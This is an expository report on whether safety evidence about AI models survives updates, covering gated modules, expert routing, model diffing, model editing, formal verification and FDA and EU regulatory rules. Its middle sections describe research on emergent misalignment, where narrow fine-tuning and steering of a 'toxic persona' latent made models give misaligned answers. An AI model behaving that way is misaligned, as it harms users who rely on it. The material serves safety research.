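Freezing is more useful if the developer adds an output instead of retraining the existing ones. Suppose a classifier scores each image for "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and chooses the label with the highest score. The developer freezes the entire network and trains a fourth score, for "e-scooter". The three old scores stay the same, so each image either keeps its old label or changes to "e-scooter".

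### An update behind a gate

A developer can make the unaffected inputs explicit by adding a gate. Let base(x) be the old network's output for an input x, a(x) the output of a newly trained addition, and g(x) a gate that controls how much of the addition to use:

output(x) = base(x) + g(x) · a(x)

When g(x) is zero, the output is exactly base(x), whatever the addition has learned. In the earlier example, software flags possible brain bleeds on images from scanner A. The company freezes the network and trains an addition for scanner B. The gate reads the scanner's name from the image file and equals 1 for B and 0 for A.

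| Image | base(x) | a(x) | g(x) | New score | Flagged at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.46 | No, as before |
| From B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.76 | Yes |
| From A, but labelled B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.76 | Yes, a changed result |

The company can keep every old test result for correctly labelled images from A without rerunning the tests. Functional-safety engineers seek this kind of boundary when they demonstrate freedom from interference. But the company now needs evidence about the gate. It must know how often hospitals' files list the wrong scanner, and whether a software upgrade could change how scanners record their names.

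Evidence about the gate may be easier to collect than evidence about diagnoses. If the gate wrongly opens for a share ε of the images from A, the update can change at most that share of the results, so

new accuracy on A ≥ old accuracy on A − ε

If the old accuracy is 93 per cent and there is one wrong opening in 1,000 images, the new accuracy is at least 92.9 per cent. The company can measure ε without a radiologist's diagnoses, because it only needs to know which scanner produced each image. But the limit applies only to average accuracy, and the affected images could include some of the most dangerous cases.

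If the company trains the gate instead of writing a rule for it, the guarantee may disappear. Many learned gates output small numbers but never exactly zero. With g(x) at 0.02 and a(x) at 0.30, an image that used to score 0.496 now scores 0.502, enough to be flagged. A gate that outputs exact zeros avoids this, but the company still has to find out which inputs produce them. Retraining the gate in a later update would also move the boundary.

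A language model processes text in fragments, and when it processes later fragments it can use the numbers it computed for earlier ones. If a gate opens for one word in a conversation, it can therefore affect everything the model writes afterwards. The old output is guaranteed only if the gate stays closed for the whole conversation.

### Adapters

An ordinary adapter is active on every input, as if its gate were always open. Biderman and colleagues' comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning is evidence that a model stays similar after a developer adds an adapter, but it does not identify any inputs on which the two versions behave identically.

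A developer can add the missing gate outside the network. If the software attaches an adapter only to requests from one hospital's account, every other customer still uses the baseline, so the old evidence applies to them. The developer has to store the adapter separately, because merging it into the original weights would affect everyone. For the hospital, the developer needs new evidence about the model with the adapter attached.

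### Experts that share a router

Some language models already contain something like gates. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each fragment of text. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the fragment. A developer might hope to confine an update to one expert.

The router makes it difficult to confine an update. Suppose it uses the top two experts for each fragment, and for some fragment of ordinary text the experts score 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0. If the developer adds an expert that scores 2.5, it replaces the one that scored 2.0. The fragment's output changes, although nobody altered the original experts. Training the router can also change which experts it chooses, even without a new expert. The experts also share the parts of the model that move information between fragments.

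*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on how well experts confine what a model learns. Jin, Ma and colleagues aimed to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from a model before releasing it. They took three open-weight models with 128 or 256 experts in each layer and added eight removable ones. During training, hazardous text could change only the new experts and ordinary text only the original ones, while both could change the router. The other shared weights stayed frozen.

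In the biology experiments, the new experts received 65 to 76 per cent of the routing weight for hazardous text, so the router had learned much of the intended separation. But on one model, Intern-S2, they also received 20 per cent of the routing weight for ordinary text. Removing the new experts lowered that model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent (guessing would score 25). To lower it to 29.6 per cent, the researchers also had to alter the model's remaining parameters. Most of the knowledge they removed had therefore been outside the new experts.

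They then fine-tuned the cleaned models on 250 million fragments of general instruction data, from which they had excluded the life sciences. In one experiment they fine-tuned the model without the removable experts. In another they reattached the experts, fine-tuned the whole model and removed the experts again. The table gives the scores on the hazardous biology test, where lower is better:

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | Fine-tuned without the experts (%) | Fine-tuned with the experts, then removed (%) |
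|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |

Reattaching the experts prevented about two thirds of the rise in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and about a quarter in Intern-S2. Ordinary methods for removing knowledge did far worse. With the strongest of these on Qwen3.5, the score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent after the same fine-tuning. Even with the experts reattached, a safety case that relied on the score before fine-tuning would have been wrong for all three models, although the training data contained no life-science material.

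The method also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. On a broad knowledge test, Qwen3.5 scored 82.4 per cent originally, 80.1 with the new experts in place and 77.2 without them. The losses in the biology experiments were concentrated in biology and health, which made up 15 per cent of the questions but 57 to 75 per cent of the decline. Across 48 comparisons on general tests, removing the experts typically changed the score by 0.6 points. The largest change was a 9.5-point drop in school mathematics in the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, which the subject of the removed text gave no reason to expect.

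### Experts trained separately

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains its experts separately so that organisations can contribute to a language model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights, and copies part of it to make an expert. It trains the copy on its own data while the public expert and the shared attention layers stay frozen. It also trains the row of the router that determines how strongly its expert responds to each fragment of text. The developers then join the experts and their rows into one model.

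The full version has 37 billion weights and eight experts, four of them active at a time. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A version with four experts averaged 47.8. Conventional mixtures trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with the same amount of data, which took twice the computation.

Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but left its performance on unrelated tasks "largely unaffected". This shows only that performance on those tasks stayed similar. The router can choose the news expert for a fragment of any text, so removing that expert could change the model's output on any task.

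The design does offer one exact guarantee. Since no expert's training depends on any other organisation's expert, removing the news expert should leave exactly the model the developers would have built without it. If they had tested that model before adding the news expert, those results would apply again after its removal. But the researchers also describe an optional step that tunes all the router's rows together after joining the experts, which would break the guarantee. Skipping this step to keep removal exact lowered the full version's average from 52.4 to 51.3.

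This helps a developer who wants to withdraw an update, but not one who wants to keep old evidence while the new expert is in use.

### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

Other researchers try to control where a network stores knowledge as it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking the gradients. The developer labels the training data and decides which weights the data with each label may change. For example, if a biology article may change only region V of the network, the training software sets the gradients for all other weights to zero when it processes that article.

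The mask limits which parameters training changes, but other inputs can still use those parameters. In a linear model with output u·x + v·x, training on biology articles might change only v, but v·x still contributes to the output for a history question. The developer can rule out an effect on history questions only by switching v off when the model answers them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses an improved form of this technique, selective gradient masking, to remove dangerous knowledge. The method reserves some weights for a subject during training and sets them to zero afterwards, which leaves the rest of the model's knowledge "mostly intact". Unlabelled biology examples still mainly changed the reserved weights. This is encouraging because real training data is never perfectly labelled, but the changes weren't confined well enough to justify keeping a test result without repeating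 the test.

Jin and colleagues say these methods also have to be in place from the start of training. They applied only the masking rule to Intern-S2, which was already trained. Removing the reserved experts then left a hazardous biology score of 68.4 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent for their full method. The rule controls where new knowledge goes but does not move what the model already knows. A developer who wants this kind of boundary in an existing model may therefore have to train a new one.

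*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) comes closest to a network with real partitions. Its method adds small auxiliary modules to the layers of a standard language model and uses the labels on the training data to determine which modules learn from it. The operator, rather than a learned router, chooses a profile, such as the core model plus the biology module, and the software switches off every other module. The paper reports that one model built this way approximates five separate models trained on filtered data.

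Suppose a company offers the core profile to the public and the biology profile to approved laboratories. If it freezes the core and retrains only the biology module, the public profile computes exactly what it did before, and its old test results remain valid. The biology profile needs new tests. Retraining the core would affect both profiles.

### A test for modular designs

A developer who claims that a modular design preserves old evidence should be able to say whether the unaffected inputs can be identified before the update, and whether the outputs for those inputs will be identical or only similar. If the outputs are identical, the old results for those inputs provably still hold, but if they are only similar, the developer has to test again.

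| Update | Can the developer name the unaffected inputs? | Output for those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the later layers and freeze the rest | No | No guarantee |
| Attach an adapter to every request | No | No guarantee |
| Attach an adapter only to chosen accounts | Yes, requests from all other accounts | Identical |
| Add an addition with a written rule as its gate | Yes, inputs for which the rule gives zero | Identical |
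| Train new experts and a shared router | No | Similar on average in tests |
| Add a separately trained expert to FlexOlmo | No | Similar on average in tests |
| Retrain one auxiliary module and freeze the core | Yes, inputs to profiles without that module | Identical |

"Identical" applies only if the developer also keeps the software and hardware that run the network the same, or shows that any changes to them do not affect its calculations.

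The updates that pass have a switch outside the learned part of the network, controlled by something like an account, a scanner's name or a profile. This suits an update that adds support for a new scanner or serves a new group of customers. It would not have helped OpenAI confine an update meant to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter people. Flattery can occur in almost any conversation, so the switch would have to be on nearly all the time.

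## Can interpretability or formal proof show what an update left unchanged?

If an update has to act on almost every input, a developer can still compare the two versions after training and try to show that nothing relevant changed beyond what they intended. That is a negative claim. If S is a set of inputs and P is a safety property that the old version had, the claim is:

for every x in S, the new version's output still satisfies P

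A single counterexample refutes the claim that an update left a behavior unchanged, but finding changes elsewhere does little to support it. Suppose an update altered how a chatbot handles medical questions, legal questions and insults. A researcher who finds only the first two changes has an accurate but incomplete list, and a developer who treats it as complete will keep outdated evidence about insults. The list can justify keeping evidence only if the search would have found any other change that mattered.

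Researchers have taken two approaches to the problem. In interpretability, they study how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that the outputs have some property.

### Searching for differences with a crosscoder

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two versions of a model to find what differs. Anyone with both versions can subtract one's activations (the numbers its units output) from the other's, but the result is hard to read, because superposition makes each unit take part in many features. A crosscoder first translates both sets of activations into a shared dictionary of features:

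1. Researchers run both versions on the same text and record the activations at one layer of each.
2. They train an encoder that turns each pair of recordings into a long list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, which ideally corresponds to one concept.
3. Alongside it they train a decoder that rebuilds both recordings from the list. Latent j has one direction for the old version and another for the new, so the old activations are roughly the sum of fⱼ · dⱼ(old) over all latents, and the new ones the sum of fⱼ · dⱼ(new).
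4. They compare the lengths of the two directions. If dⱼ(old) has almost no length, the old version apparently doesn't use that concept, and the latent counts as specific to the new version.
5. They read the texts that activate such a latent to work out what it represents, then add it to the model's activations to see whether the behaviour follows.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the fourth step can give false results. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with Google's chat-tuned version of it. With the standard crosscoder, they found 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat version, but most failed a closer check.

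One cause is the penalty that keeps the list sparse, which also shortens the directions. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the new version and 0.15 in the old. For each version, training picks the length d that minimises

(a − d)² + 0.4d

where a is the true strength and 0.4d is the penalty. The best length is a − 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The new version gets a length of 0.8 and the old one gets zero, so the concept looks new although the old version had it all along. The other cause is that the dictionary may describe the same concept with one latent in the new version and a combination of different latents in the old.

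To catch both errors, the researchers measured how well each supposedly new latent explained the old version's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text instead of penalising length. Most of the chat-specific latents it found were genuine, and many were easy to interpret. Some activated on requests the model should refuse, and others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings.

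A falsely reported new feature wastes a developer's time, but a missed change can lead the developer to keep safety evidence that no longer holds. The results on missed changes are less encouraging. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added everything the crosscoder had learned about the chat model, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over whole responses, this closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' outputs, measured by KL divergence, and over the first few tokens it closed 78 per cent. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses, so the part it missed mattered to the model's behaviour at least as much as the part it captured.

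A shared latent may still have changed in the update. The score in the fourth step compares only lengths, and later layers might use the same concept differently after the update. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one that now appears in different circumstances. An assessor would want to know about both kinds of change.

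### Traces of narrow training

A simpler method doesn't use a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each piece. They then translated this average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

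Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, and the most prominent meaningful word in its average difference was "cat". For some distilled models, this method could therefore reveal changes that a review of the training data would miss.

The researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. The agent could put five questions to each pair of versions, and it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that had 50 questions but no activation differences did so in 39 per cent. The first agent got most of the specific details right for only 30 per cent of the models, and the second agent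 for 1 per cent.

These were easy cases because each model's training examples all had something in common. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. Tuning a base model for chat left little or no trace, although it changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a few false facts about baking does. A developer who found no such traces after a typical commercial update would learn almost nothing about what had stayed the same.

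### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers used model diffing to explain why narrow training on bad advice can make a model behave badly elsewhere. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but learns from one model, on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining text. They then applied this dictionary of 2.1 million latents to the model before and after fine-tuning.

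They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen on questions that elicit misaligned answers, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model by adding each of these latents to its activations, to see which ones produced misalignment. This left ten latents. The one with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

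*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering single latents made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

This is strong evidence about the cause of a known change, because the researchers could turn the behaviour up and down. But their procedure requires a behaviour to explain and a set of questions that reveal it, so it cannot begin until someone has noticed the problem. The ranking also gives little information about the latents below the cut-off, many of which may also have changed, either by less or on questions outside the set.

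Such a search can miss important changes. OpenAI first looked only for latents that had become more active. Its follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined those that had become less active and found one linked to the model's normal role as a helpful assistant. Restoring that latent brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent, a stronger corrective effect than that of any other latent.

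### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers use model diffing to look for changes after training. In model editing, developers try to make a precise change, usually by rewriting a few weights so that the model answers one factual question differently. If they could find where a model stores each fact, they might be able to change one fact without affecting anything else.

Causal tracing is one way to look for the layers that carry a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model answers "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the building's name reduces that probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time, with the noise still in place. If restoring some layers brings "Seattle" back, those layers seem to carry the fact.

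Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact helps with editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried to overwrite each one at several layers with an editing method called ROME. If tracing finds the right place, edits there should work best. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

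Edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. An edit at layer 6 can therefore override a fact that tracing places in layer 18, so leaving layer 18 unchanged does not guarantee that earlier evidence about the fact still holds.

Hase and colleagues did find one variant of the editing task in which tracing was related to success. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

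### Side effects of editing

Edits also affect facts that nobody meant to change. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two widely used methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, substantially weakened models' mathematics, language inference and sentiment recognition when they changed thousands of facts at once. *MedKIT* (2026) found that the same two methods disturbed neighbouring medical facts as well as general abilities. Methods that add a separate memory to the model, such as WISE, left neighbouring facts almost unchanged. But in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*'s tests, WISE failed to preserve the general abilities of one of the two models, so a separate memory does not guarantee that an edit stays local.

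Newer editing methods do less damage. In *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was only 2.6 per cent higher after 1,000 edits than after 200. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edited models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and found no drop in performance on six general tests.

Such averages can hide individual errors. Researchers usually check an edit's effects on a list of related facts chosen in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) argues that these lists cannot show which other facts the edit unexpectedly corrupted.

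The design in *EngramEdit* (2026) is more promising for carrying over old evidence. It edits a model that looks up stored numbers for particular short sequences of words, and it changes only the entries for selected sequences. A text that uses no altered entry should therefore receive exactly the same output as before, and software could check this for each old test by recording which entries it used. Some entries serve many unrelated texts, so the method also penalises large changes to those. The experiments measured task scores, which is a weaker test than checking for identical output. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks, with a larger loss on one of them.

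### Building a network with separable circuits

Most interpretability researchers try to understand networks that developers trained without regard to readability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train language models that were easier to understand from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

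The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest part, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the text.

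To test a circuit, the researchers froze every other part of the model at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest, performance collapsed. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages over all the preceding text, so they also correctly predicted that a long enough list would dilute the count and mislead the model.

With circuits like these, a developer could begin to draw a dependency graph inside a network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. In the test, the researchers froze the signals through the other 32. Even if an update changed none of the nine, new signals might arrive through the other 32 and change how the network handles quotation marks, so the developer would have to account for those too. The components of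 the bracket-counting circuit have far more connections, well over a thousand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can explain. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, the model should perform as if the weight had never been removed, and switching the weight on only where the rule did not apply should make little difference.

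| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps a lot, but about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still lack a short explanation that holds up on new text. Some of these weights have so little effect that this hardly matters, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter have a reliable explanation.

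Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading commercial model. One of their suggestions is to train a sparse model to imitate a large one only on a narrow but important matter, such as refusing requests, and use it to support a safety case. That evidence would depend on how faithfully the sparse model imitates the large one, including after each update.

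### When a bound carries an old proof over

Formal verification can prove the negative claim itself, because a proof can cover every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many, while a test checks only one. The simplest way to extend an old proof to a new version of the model is to show that the update cannot have changed the outputs enough to violate the proven property.

Suppose a small network steers a model car, and the steering angle must never exceed 10 degrees. A verifier has proved that the old version never exceeds 8 degrees for inputs of length 1 or less, which leaves a margin of 2 degrees. The developer then retrains only the first layer, which changes that layer's output by at most 0.01 for any of these inputs.

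The effect on the steering angle depends on how much the later layers can magnify a difference. The largest possible magnification is a Lipschitz constant. If each later layer has a constant of at most K, and the rectified units between them never widen a difference, then a network with n layers satisfies

change in steering angle ≤ 0.01 × Kⁿ⁻¹

| Layers | Bound if K = 1 | Bound if K = 1.1 | Bound if K = 2 |
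|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01° | 0.012° | 0.04° |
| 20 | 0.01° | 0.061° | 5,243° |
| 100 | 0.01° | 125° | 6 × 10²⁷ degrees |

With three layers, the bound is far below the margin in every column, so the old proof still applies and the developer doesn't need to run the new network. With 20 layers and a constant of 2, the bound is useless, even if the real change is tiny.

Bounds of this kind become loose because they assume that every layer magnifies the difference as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound allows fourfold magnification, but the two layers combined leave the difference unchanged. A verifier can calculate a tighter bound by analysing several layers together, though this takes more computation.

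The same reasoning applies when an unchanged network has to handle new inputs. If the three-layer car network has a constant of 2 in every layer, its overall constant is at most 8. An input within 0.1 of the region covered by the old proof can change the steering angle by at most 0.8 degrees, so the proof still holds. At a distance of 0.3 the bound is 2.4 degrees, which exceeds the margin, so the developer needs new evidence.

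### Keeping a proof intact during retraining

A developer can also reuse the intermediate steps of a proof. Many verifiers work through a network layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every possible output of each unit. If the ranges for the last layer satisfy the safety property, the proof is complete. After an update to one layer, the developer has to check only that the new layer keeps its outputs within the old ranges, because the rest of the proof relies on nothing else about that layer. This resembles the assume-guarantee reasoning that Rushby applied to aircraft software.

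For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, w·x) for x between 0 and 1, the next layer multiplies this by 10, and the final output must not exceed 8. With w at 0.5, the unit's output is at most 0.5. The proof uses a looser bound of 0.6, which limits the final output to 6. If retraining raises w to 0.58, the unit stays within that bound and the old proof still holds. If w rises to 0.7, the unit can exceed the bound, so the old proof no longer applies, even though the final output is at most 7 and the network is still safe.

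*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* builds this check into training. The method attaches a certificate to each property a verifier has proved, and the certificate gives a range for every unit. During retraining, the method generates a few extra examples from the region each certificate covers and penalises changes that would push units out of their ranges. After each pass through the data, it adjusts any weights that have broken a certificate, or relaxes the ranges where the proof allows.

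One example is a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, built for ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. The developer wants to retrain it for one kind of encounter without losing a proof that it never advises "no conflict" in another kind. A second network, with three hidden layers of ten units, recognises handwritten digits. It first learns 0 and 1, and must then learn 2 and 3 using added units. These take input from the old units but send nothing back.

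The researchers report that their method kept every verified property in networks trained on four data sets, whereas existing continual-learning methods often lost some. This comes closer than anything in interpretability to what derivative certification needs, because the developer can choose before the update what must not change and prove afterwards that it did not. But the guarantee covers only the chosen properties. For the digits, these were that the network's answers would not change if someone altered the pixels of 25 particular images very slightly, so the certificates don't cover any other images.

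### Faster proofs about the new network

If an update breaks the old proof, the developer can still use it as a guide to a new one. Complete verifiers, which always either prove a property or find a counterexample, usually work by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier first calculates a rough bound on the output. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the verifier picks a rectified unit and considers separately the inputs that switch it on and those that leave it off. It repeats this until it has settled every case.

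*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* introduces a tool, IVAN, that records which divisions were useful for the old network. In a small worked example, an ordinary verifier calculates nine bounds for the old network and nine more for the new one. IVAN starts from the old cases, discards a division that had helped little, and calculates only three bounds for the new network. In experiments, it made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the collision-avoidance networks.

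The paper also explains why this is harder than checking a new version of an ordinary program. A programmer's change often affects only a small part of a large program, so a verifier can keep its results for the rest. Most updates to a neural network alter the weights in one or many layers, so IVAN has to recalculate every bound it relies on.

Differential verification proves a limit on how far the outputs of the old and new networks can differ anywhere in a region of inputs, rather than proving a property of the new network directly. Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.01x, for x between 0 and 10. A verifier that analyses them separately finds output ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 20.1, which alone would allow a difference of up to 20.1. Tools such as ReluDiff instead track the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Here that difference is 0.01x, so it never exceeds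 0.1. Any property that the old network satisfied within that region by a margin greater than 0.1 therefore also holds for the new one, without a separate proof.

Other researchers try to guarantee in advance that a repair will be local. A network of rectified units divides its inputs into regions, and within each region it behaves like a simple linear function. REASSURE, a repair method by Fu and Li, adds a patch that acts on the region containing the faulty input. With a single input x, for example, a developer could subtract a multiple of

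max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

This expression peaks at x = 0.5 and is exactly zero below 0.4 and above 0.6. The repair can correct a wrong output at 0.5, and every old test result outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 remains valid. The patch acts as its own gate, because the expression itself, rather than a label such as a scanner's name, determines where it applies. However, a repair confined to one small region corrects only the inputs there.

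### Size and specification

The two fields work with networks of very different sizes. The collision-avoidance network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. The public model at the core of FlexOlmo has 7 billion weights, more than 500,000 times as many, and is small for a language model. In 2024, *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* described verification as possible for small to medium-sized networks.

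A much faster tool may still be unable to check a much larger network. In the worst case, a complete verifier has to consider every combination of units being on or off, so each additional unit doubles the work. A tool that is 3.8 times as fast could handle fewer than two more units in the same time in that case. Verifiers usually avoid most of these combinations by choosing their cases well, but the methods described here would still be far from able to verify a language model.

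Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement to prove. Engineers can write down the conditions under which a collision-avoidance system must not report "no conflict", because its five inputs are numbers with physical meanings. Nobody has a formula that separates flattery from deserved praise. Proving that two versions of a chatbot give nearly the same probabilities for every possible text would not require a definition of flattery, but an update worth making would usually make that statement false for some texts.

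Interpretability works on much larger models and does not need such a formula, so developers can use it to decide what to test again. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the rise in the toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models tested from the others, and that the most relevant latents could do so with a single prompt. A rise in that latent after an update would give the developer good reason to repeat every test for misalignment. The developer would still need those tests if it did not rise, because the update might have produced bad behaviour through other latents.

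## What evidence do regulators and developers accept when a change cannot be located?

Developers of language models cannot yet use interpretability or formal proof to establish what an update left unchanged. They update their models anyway, so regulators have to decide what evidence to accept. Under some rules, regulators rely on a plan for the change that they saw beforehand. Under others, they rely on a measure of how large the change was, or on a comparison of the complete old and new models. A developer who can use none of these has to test the new version directly, and the number of tests needed depends on how rare failures have to be.

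### Changes agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer of a medical device get permission for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts:

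1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), this includes how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the model, evaluates its performance and delivers the update.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of carrying out the plan. In a 2024 draft for all types of device, the FDA (2024) also included the manufacturer's plan for reducing those risks.

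Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make each listed change without a new submission. Some changes still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's notice of the 2024 edition allows manufacturers to take another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA also asks the manufacturer to use the impact assessment to compare the device with and without each modification, explain how one modification affects another, and describe the cumulative effect of all the modifications.

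Suppose the company that sells the brain-bleed software expects to add support for a new scanner every year. Its plan could describe retraining the network on images from each new scanner. The protocol could require the company to test every new version on images from the older scanners, and to reject any version whose detection rate is more than 1 percentage point below that of the version the FDA originally authorised. If the protocol instead compared each version with the previous one, the detection rate could fall by 5 points over five updates without any version being rejected.

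Under such a plan, the FDA approves a procedure that stays the same when the weights change, so it doesn't have to believe that retraining leaves anything unchanged. The company produces new test results for each version, using the same acceptance limit and expert diagnoses.

The company chooses the tests before anyone knows what a particular update will do, so the tests can miss new faults. If retraining made the software miss bleeds in patients with metal implants, and the tests included no such patients, the new version would pass. That risk seems tolerable for a device with one narrow job, whose likely errors doctors already know, but it would be much greater for a chatbot.

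The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI in many regulated products. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

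It is unclear from the definition whether an unplanned update affects compliance only when the system no longer meets the requirements, or whenever the original proof of compliance no longer holds. On the first reading, a provider could retrain the system, run some tests and conclude that no new assessment is necessary, while on the second, almost any unplanned retraining would require one. Many providers may also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outside body will not always have examined the plan, whereas the FDA examines such plans itself.

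These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but did not amend either provision. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

### Measuring the size of a change

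The EU has a different rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) observed that techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore adopted a broad definition, under which a model's lifecycle starts with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and it remains the same model if the original provider trains it further, even after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training includes fine-tuning for a specialised purpose.

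Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

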